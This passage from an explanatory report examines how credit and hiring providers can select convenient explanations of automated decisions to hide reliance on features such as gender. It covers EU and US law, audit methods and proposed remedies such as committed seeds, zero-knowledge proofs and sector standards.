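The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as an excuse for withholding information. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's secrets, and that the Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An outsider can therefore see what Bob kept back, but only if someone starts a dispute.

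The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person acts on a system's output. The right applies to systems with listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's official online text as amended in July 2026, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the "main elements" of the decision.

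The article doesn't define a main element, so a bank could use the three largest SHAP values, the features in the shortest counterfactual, or the top entries in a list where it has merged sex with age. The article also applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so the GDPR will still govern many credit refusals.

The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, notes that Article 86 gives no detailed instructions on how to comply. The ministry also says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A provider that picks an explanation because it leaves the applicant without a claim would prevent the explanation from serving that purpose, while arguably satisfying the article's wording.

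It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act began to apply in general on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law passed in July, left that date in place. But the amendment postponed the main obligations for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The reasons given in its preamble are late standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

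Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended provision on dates, shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that Article 86 will have no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list directly.

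### What US law leaves to the provider

The US rule for credit is older and more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Barocas and colleagues wrote in 2019 that lenders must give the actual reasons and may not omit any principal factor. Goethals and colleagues wrote in 2023 that choosing among explanations was completely unregulated, which is too strong for US lending.

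However, the regulation doesn't clearly define a principal reason. The official interpretation lets a lender measure her shortfall against either of the two averages described earlier, and the choice can change the notice. Suppose a lender scores five factors, and an applicant gets 78 points when she needs 128:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
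|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 40 | 20 |
| Debt | 15 | 30 | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Credit history | 25 | 35 | 10 | 36 | 11 |
| Years worked | 10 | 16 | 6 | 22 | 12 |
| Postcode | 8 | 17 | 9 | 14 | 6 |

Lenders usually give an applicant they turn down no more than four reasons. If the lender compares her with the average of those who just passed, the notice includes postcode and leaves out years worked. Comparing her with the average of all applicants does the reverse. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning postcode, which can stand in for race, can therefore choose the second comparison and still follow the official interpretation. The ban on leaving out a principal reason doesn't prevent this, because the method determines which reasons are principal.

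The notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, either. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Someone with six years who reads "length of employment" on her notice might decide to stay longer, which would keep her in the less favoured group.

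In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, told lenders that they must give specific reasons however complex their model is. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the explanations' accuracy. This requirement would count against a poor surrogate, but Bob could meet it with any of his correct explanations.

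The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents, in a notice titled *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). In the notice, the bureau doesn't dispute the content of any of them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) says the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Lenders still have to follow Regulation B, and NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

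### Evidence from real providers

Little of this shows how providers choose explanations in practice. Barocas and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was entirely unclear which methods lenders used to find principal reasons, because the regulation doesn't specify a method and nobody discusses the matter. An outsider therefore couldn't tell which column of the table above a lender had used, let alone why.

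The Dun & Bradstreet case is a proven failure to explain, but it differs from Bob's. The Austrian court found that the company had given the customer too little information, but did not find that it had computed several explanations and sent her the most convenient one.

Journalists have exposed the kind of fact that would give a company a reason to steer its explanations. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool after discovering that it was biased against women, a case Greene and colleagues mention. The story was about the tool's scores, not what Amazon told rejected candidates.

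Even a misleading explanation doesn't prove a motive. Imagine three banks that all send Alice the letter Bob sent:

- The first uses software that someone set up years ago with gender excluded, and nobody has looked at the settings since.
- The second excluded gender to keep its advice usable. An internal test later showed that the model relies on gender, but the bank changed nothing.
- The third ran an unrestricted search for Alice, read the result about gender, and deleted it.

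The first bank is careless, like the data scientists who told Krishna and colleagues that they settle disagreements between methods by habit. The third chose deliberately. The second is harder to classify because it may still believe in its original reason. Goethals and colleagues count only providers who knowingly put their own interest first, so the second bank would qualify if it kept the setting to avoid trouble. An investigator would need records of what each bank computed and what its staff knew to tell the three apart (see the next section).

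Such cases would rarely become public even if the third bank's conduct were common. Alice received a true letter, followed it and got her loan, so she has no reason to complain. An examiner who tests the letter against the model will find it correct. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes over automated decisions to end in negotiation, not in court. The Dun & Bradstreet customer knew that she had not received a proper explanation, and she did go to court, over a contract worth €10 a month. The Court of Justice alone took almost three years to answer the questions in her case.

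A lack of proven cases would therefore be weak evidence that providers don't steer explanations. Suppose someone thinks steering is equally likely to be common or to almost never happen, and that if it is common, there is a 10% chance each year that a case becomes public. After one year without a case, their probability that steering is common should fall only from 50% to 47%. After ten such years, it should fall substantially, to 26%.

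Explanations of this kind were still rare in consumer products in 2023, so most industries haven't had ten years in which anyone could have been caught shaping them. US lenders have, because they have been sending out the principal reasons for adverse credit decisions for decades. But they don't disclose how they derive those reasons, so their yearly chance of exposure is probably well below 10%.

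## Whether cherry-picking can be detected or prevented

To prove that Bob cherry-picked Alice's explanation, an auditor has to show that Bob's procedure ranked another explanation higher. But the auditor sees only what the bank states about its model, methods, seeds and ranking criterion, and Bob can leave something out. Hinns and colleagues examine how well an auditor can detect cherry-picking with three levels of access.

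| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | The stated model, methods, seeds and criterion, with the code | Whether each letter ranks first under the stated criterion |
| Partial procedure | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds, or a model open only to queries | Whether the letters look like the stated method's usual output |
| Explanations only | Letters that customers or journalists have pooled | Whether the letters contradict each other or the bank's account of its model |

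### Checking letters against the full procedure

In Hinns and colleagues' main test, Bob explains the decisions of a random forest trained on the Adult Income data. For each person he runs the random-search version of DiCE with ten seeds, which gives up to ten different counterfactuals. He tells the auditor that he always sends the one closest to the person's own details. In fact he also applies a penalty to any counterfactual that changes sex, marital status or relationship, so large that he sends one only when he has no alternative. (The printed formula would reward such counterfactuals, evidently because of a sign slip.)

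The auditor reruns the ten seeds for the first ten people in the test data and measures the distances. Bob's explanations are never closer than the best candidates and are further away on average, so the auditor catches him.

Bob does better if he claims to prefer sparsity, meaning as few changes as possible. His hidden rule now treats a counterfactual that changes any of the three features as if it changed every feature. For the same ten people, each of his letters changes as few features as the best candidate, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. Among the first 100 people, 8 letters change more features than necessary, which is enough to expose him.

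Two counterfactuals rarely tie on distance, but many tie on the number of features they change, and Bob can then send whichever tied counterfactual leaves out sex. Hinns and colleagues take frequent ties as a sign that a criterion is too coarse. Their definition of cherry-picking also requires a fixed rule for breaking ties, but in this test the auditor compares only the number of changes. If Bob had to state a rule such as "choose the lowest seed", the auditor could check that too and would probably catch him more often.

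The size of the audit also matters. If 8% of Bob's letters would give him away, a random sample of ten includes none of them 43% of the time. The auditor needs a random sample of 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Why a matching rerun proves little

Both tests assume that Bob disclosed every run. If he tries seeds 1 to 50 on Alice's application and records only seed 37, an auditor who enters 37 still gets her letter exactly. The match shows that the stated procedure can produce the letter, but not whether Bob tried other seeds and discarded the results.

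The same gap exists for methods without randomness. Bob can try several distance measures or lists of permitted features, keep the combination he likes, and hand over clean code for that combination alone.

Chou and colleagues find the same weakness in audits of models. An auditor who receives the training data and the code for the model a company picked can reproduce that model by refitting it, but cannot see the search that led to it. Of the kinds of disclosure they compare, only a search plan registered in advance would reveal the search. They mapped 54 laws, guidance documents and standards on high-stakes models, along with 11 court rulings, and found no setting that requires such a plan, though researchers sometimes register one voluntarily.

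### Audits without the seeds

An auditor who knows the method but not the seeds cannot rebuild the list of candidates. The auditor can only compare the quality of Bob's letters with what the method normally produces.

Hinns and colleagues tried this with 50 seeds for training the model and 50 for running DiCE. For each seed, they ran DiCE twice, once allowing it to change any feature and once barring it from changing the sensitive ones, and averaged the results over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search had better sparsity, meaning it changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one.

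These results depend heavily on chance because this version of DiCE chooses features at random. It copies one feature from another person's record, then two, and so on, and stops at the first combination that flips the decision.

The restricted search would have won about half the pairs if barring the features had no effect. It did not, so the restriction had a measurable effect. But an auditor usually has one set of letters rather than a hundred matched pairs, and cannot tell a restricted search from an unlucky seed. Closeness and plausibility were no better for detecting the restriction. The restricted runs fell within the range of ordinary runs, often near the middle, and switching between DiCE's own search algorithms made a larger difference than restricting the search.

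All these tests use quality scores, but an auditor could also count which features the letters mention. If an unrestricted search would mention sex in 10% of letters, the chance that 50 letters in a row omit it by luck is only 0.5%. An outsider with enough letters and some idea of what the method usually returns could therefore notice that the feature is missing. But the bank might readily admit that it bars sex from the search to keep its advice usable, and the count wouldn't show whether the model uses sex.

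An auditor who can query the model can find that out without the letters. The auditor can change only the gender on Alice's application and see that the model then approves it, which is the explanation Bob withheld. Hinns and colleagues point out that finding one explanation ranked above the one given proves cherry-picking, while clearing Bob would require checking every candidate explanation.

Searching for one damning example can take little computation, since testing 1,000 refused women by changing only their recorded gender takes 1,000 queries. This test would miss cases in which the applicant also needed a slightly higher income, so a thorough auditor would combine the change of gender with small changes to other features. It would also miss a model that uses part-time work as a stand-in for gender. The bank could also answer the queries with a different model from the one it uses on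 customers, unless something prevents it from switching models.

### Letters alone

Customers who pool their letters have the least information for detecting cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who cannot rule out any model, explanation method or ranking criterion cannot detect it. In that case, any letter could have come from some combination of model and method, and no finite check could exclude a better-ranked alternative.

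The proof depends heavily on that assumption, which allows even a "method" that returns the same answer whatever the model does. No real auditor has to take that possibility seriously. The assumption also makes the definition of cherry-picking meaningless, because nearly every letter a bank sends would meet it. If every model is possible, so is one that would have approved Alice for one more euro, and under a closeness criterion that explanation would beat almost any a bank has ever sent.

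Hinns and colleagues claim only that, in practice, the set of possible explanations for one applicant is normally far too large to search. The set is at most countable, and usually finite, because computers store numbers with limited precision.

Knowing even a little about the model helps. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and applies a cut-off. In fact its rule is an exclusive-or: it approves a man who earns €50,000 or less and a woman who earns more than that, and refuses everyone else. Two refused customers compare letters:

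- A woman earning €40,000 reads that she would have got the loan with an income of €51,000.
- A man earning €60,000 reads that he would have got the loan with an income of €49,000.

In a linear model, more income either helps everyone or hurts everyone. No linear model could have produced both letters, so the bank has misdescribed its model. Hinns and colleagues generalise this with the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of models can sort into yes and no in every possible way. If the letters together imply a pattern too complicated for the stated family to produce, the bank's account is false.

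Bob could avoid the contradiction by telling one of the two customers that a different gender would have been enough, so a bank trying to hide gender is the most likely to send a contradictory pair of letters. But the check is only as strong as the bank's claim about its model. Hinns and colleagues note that linear scorecards have long been standard in retail banking, and that this is by custom, not law. If a bank says only that it uses "machine learning", no pair of letters would be inconsistent with that claim.

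### How many letters an audit needs

A group of customers might ask the simpler question of whether the explanations are accurate at all. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many letters the group would need to answer it. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within some region around the customer. For example, a letter might say that the bank refuses people with an income below €30,000 and less than three years of work. To test this rule, the group needs the bank's decisions on other applicants who fit the description.

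A pool of 1,000 letters contains about ten useful cases if the description fits 1% of applicants, but almost certainly none besides the customer's own if it fits one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of applicants covered by the smallest region the locality, λ, and prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ. With too few cases, the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also describe an auditing procedure that needs a number of cases that grows at about the same rate, so the bound is close to the number actually required.

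The regions can be tiny. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle one a different answer from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with 10 features and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

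Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that collectives of users can never audit explanations, and that an outside auditor needs more access to the model. "Never" is too strong for a small scorecard, since they accept that if-then rules can be auditable when the data have few features. Their example using spheres is also deliberately difficult. Their analysis doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP value doesn't come with a region in which it is supposed to hold.

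The bigger limitation for Alice is that, according to Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, passing an audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust. The audit is designed to catch invented explanations, but both of Bob's were true.

*XAudit* (2022) finds that explanations can also help auditors by reducing the number of queries needed to audit a model, though the savings vary greatly with the type of explanation. Its worst-case results are pessimistic, but in its experiments the average saving was significant for every type. It leaves open what happens when the explanations are wrong. Correct but selectively chosen explanations cause a different problem. Bob's letter gives an auditor accurate information about income and years worked but none about gender, which the auditor wants to test.

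### Publishing the recipe and fixing the seeds

Because checks after the fact are so weak, Hinns and colleagues put standardisation in advance ahead of measuring quality afterwards. Their recommendations and other proposed remedies block different strategies:

| Remedy | What it blocks | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Switching methods or settings from customer to customer | Publish a convenient specification |
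| Seeds declared in advance | Rerunning until the result suits | Choose the method, settings and permitted features |
| Results from many runs | Passing off a lucky run as typical | Choose the settings that all the runs share |
| Several explanations per decision | Picking one from a list | Keep a feature out of the whole list |
| Proof from a committed model | Swapping models, changing settings, rerunning | Commit to convenient settings, or reword the result |
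| Standard set by a regulator | Choosing a convenient specification | Use whatever the standard leaves open |
| Readable model, shown to the applicant | Choosing among explanations of a hidden model | Use a stand-in for the sensitive feature |

A published specification has to cover every step up to the letter itself, including how the bank groups features, how many reasons it lists and how it words them. If it stops at "SHAP with 100 background cases", Bob can still merge sex with age afterwards. For a surrogate, it should also include the score the bank trained it on, because readers could then see any term that rewards looking fair.

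Hinns and colleagues also want providers to state the computing budget as a number of steps rather than a time limit. A search that stops after ten seconds can return different counterfactuals on a faster machine, so the auditor's rerun might not match an honest bank's letter.

The bank also has to keep the model that made the decision. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of deployed models, so that a dispute concerns the version in use at the time. If Bob's bank has replaced its model since it refused Alice, an auditor can't check her explanation by rerunning it on the new one.

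*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that Kernel SHAP, a common version of the method, samples feature combinations when there are too many to try them all, and that its seed setting doesn't control which ones it samples. So a bank could declare its seed honestly and still be unable to reproduce its letter.

Letting the provider choose the seed also gives it a small advantage. If Bob tries 100 seeds before he declares one for explaining Alice's simple score, the most favorable will typically produce a background of about 62 women among 100 cases, which moves the SHAP value of sex from −0.10 to about −0.076. If he uses that background for everyone, the advantage applies to every woman he refuses. A seed that Bob can't choose, such as one a regulator draws after he has fixed everything else, would remove this advantage.

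### Showing more runs or more explanations

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends reporting how explanations vary over repeated runs instead of presenting a single run as the explanation. For the German Credit applicant described earlier, the bank would report that four features each made the top three in three of five runs. This would show that the data don't support a firm list of three.

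This takes five times as long as a single run. It also needs declared seeds, because Bob could otherwise run batches of five until he found one he liked. Every run in a batch shares the same settings, so a women-only background gives sex a value of zero in all of them, and a bank could correctly report that its explanation was perfectly stable.

Sending several counterfactuals prevents the kind of choice Bob made for Alice. If each unrestricted run of the search has a 20% chance of producing a counterfactual that mentions gender, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one. But if the bank has barred gender from the search, none of the ten letters will mention it.

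Several explanations also reveal more of the model and are harder to read than one, so a bank might keep the full set for an examiner. That would protect Alice only if an examiner reviewed it.

### Proving that the letter came from the committed model

Many banks won't publish their models, so an outsider can't rerun them to check an explanation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to let a customer check an explanation without seeing the model.

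The first is a commitment, a short string that the bank calculates from its model's weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later find different weights that match it. The bank can commit to its LIME settings in the same way or make them public.

The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the private numbers in it. With each decision, the bank sends the explanation and a proof that it ran LIME correctly, with the committed settings, on the committed model. The customer's software verifies the proof.

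The system also prevents the bank from controlling the random numbers. During set-up, the bank commits to a secret number. When a customer asks for an explanation, she sends a random number of her own, and a public function turns the sum of the two into the variants that LIME tests. Neither side can predict or steer the result alone. If the bank dislikes the explanation, it can't generate another without asking the customer for a new number.

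Ordinary proofs of this kind are slow, so Yadav and colleagues avoid proving every step of the calculation. For example, LIME fits its linear formula by solving an optimisation problem. The bank proves that its answer is within a small margin of the best possible one, which takes much less work than proving each step.

In tests on three standard datasets, including German Credit, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes long. The networks were very small, with two layers of 16 units, and the server had 64 processors. LIME used 300 variants per explanation, compared with 5,000 in Patel's tests. At 1.5 minutes each, the proofs for 1,000 refusals in a day would take 25 hours on one such server, though Yadav and colleagues did not try running them in parallel.

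One variant first looks for the nearest point where the decision changes, then explains that point instead. Each proof took almost five minutes, and the explanations were at least as faithful as standard LIME's.

ExpProof blocks reruns, changes of settings between customers, and the use of one model for decisions and another for explanations. It also fixes a weakness in the query test described above, because the bank has to explain the model it committed to. Yadav and colleagues say that ExpProof doesn't help if the bank trained the model to produce harmless-looking explanations. The proof covers a list of features and numbers but not the letter, so Bob can still merge, drop or reword the items unless the letter has to include the full list.

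### A convenient specification, fixed in advance

Every remedy that relies on commitment stops Bob from tailoring the explanation to Alice, but he can still test recipes on last year's applicants before he commits and choose one that suits him overall.

Suppose he compares two SHAP backgrounds on 1,000 refused women. Sex is among the top three reasons for 300 of them with background A and for 120 with background B. It is in the top three with both backgrounds for 40 women.

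| What Bob may do | Letters that mention sex |
|---|---|
| Commit to background A | 300 |
| Commit to background B | 120 |
| Choose A or B for each woman | 40 |
| Commit to a women-only background | 0 |

Commitment prevents Bob from getting down to 40 letters by choosing separately for each woman. But he can still commit to B, and every one of his letters will be reproducible, with declared seeds and a valid proof. By Hinns and colleagues' definition, he hasn't cherry-picked anything.

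The last row shows how commitment and publication differ. If the committed specification is secret, nobody learns that it compares women only with women. Publishing it would reveal this, but would help less with background B, which might look ordinary.

Registering the recipe before training the model would stop Bob from testing recipes on it. Chou and colleagues cite the precedent of drug trials, where researchers have to register their statistical analysis. They think this suits one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, better than deployed models, which companies keep updating. Bob could still register a recipe that suits him, since a women-only background hides sex whatever the model turns out to do.

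### Standards and readable models

A regulator can take away the choice of specification by setting one for a whole sector. Hinns and colleagues suggest that banking standards should cover the ranking criterion, the features a search may change, the types of model, the counterfactual methods and the form of the report. A bank would then have to explain any departure, which would draw attention to it.

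No such standard seems close. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reports that there are no globally accepted explanation methods and no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete. It found only a few national financial authorities with guidelines on managing model risk, and only a couple of those guidelines explicitly mention explainability.

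Existing guidance also leaves many choices open. The international body for insurance supervisors suggests that insurers could be allowed to use complex AI on the condition that they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME. The insurer would still choose the background, the kernel width, how to group features and how many reasons to give. Even a small gap in the rules can matter. For example, Regulation B permits two averages, which can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

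Some firms might be unable to follow a detailed standard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. A bank in that position can't publish a full specification unless its supplier discloses one. The United Arab Emirates' central bank considers a supplier's model unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

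A standard can also be wrong. If it required every bank to leave out features that applicants can't change, it would make Bob's omission compulsory. The standard would then also have to require an unrestricted search for the examiner.

The most thorough remedy is to use a model that people can read instead of explaining a hidden one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give decision trees as an example. The insurance supervisors' guidance says that insurers could consider simpler models where the risk is high or the explanation tools have limitations. If Bob had to give Alice his actual rule, which is only a few lines long, she would see how it uses gender.

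This works only for short rules. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people can follow only about seven rules at once, and a decision tree with 300 branches is readable only in principle. Short rules may also be less accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow complex models that perform better if firms add safeguards, and a bank could reasonably argue that a more accurate model wrongly refuses fewer people.

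The bank also has to show people the model. If it keeps a readable model to itself and sends people only one sentence about it, Bob can choose that sentence as freely as before. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment shows how much can depend on which rules people see.

Even the full rule doesn't always show its effects. If it refuses part-time workers and most of them are women, Alice would need the bank's figures on refused applicants to discover the effect on women.
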